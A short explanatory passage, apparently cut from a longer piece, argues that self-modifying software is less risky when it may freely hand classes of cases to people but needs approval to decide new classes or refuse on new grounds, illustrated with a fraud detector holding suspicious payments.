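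Software that changes its own rules carries much less risk if it can freely stop deciding a class of cases and send them to a person, but needs approval before it decides a new class or refuses anyone on a new ground. A fraud detector could then hold a suspicious payment at once, while a person decided what should happen to similar payments in future. Sending more cases to people does make the queue longer, as at the park gate.
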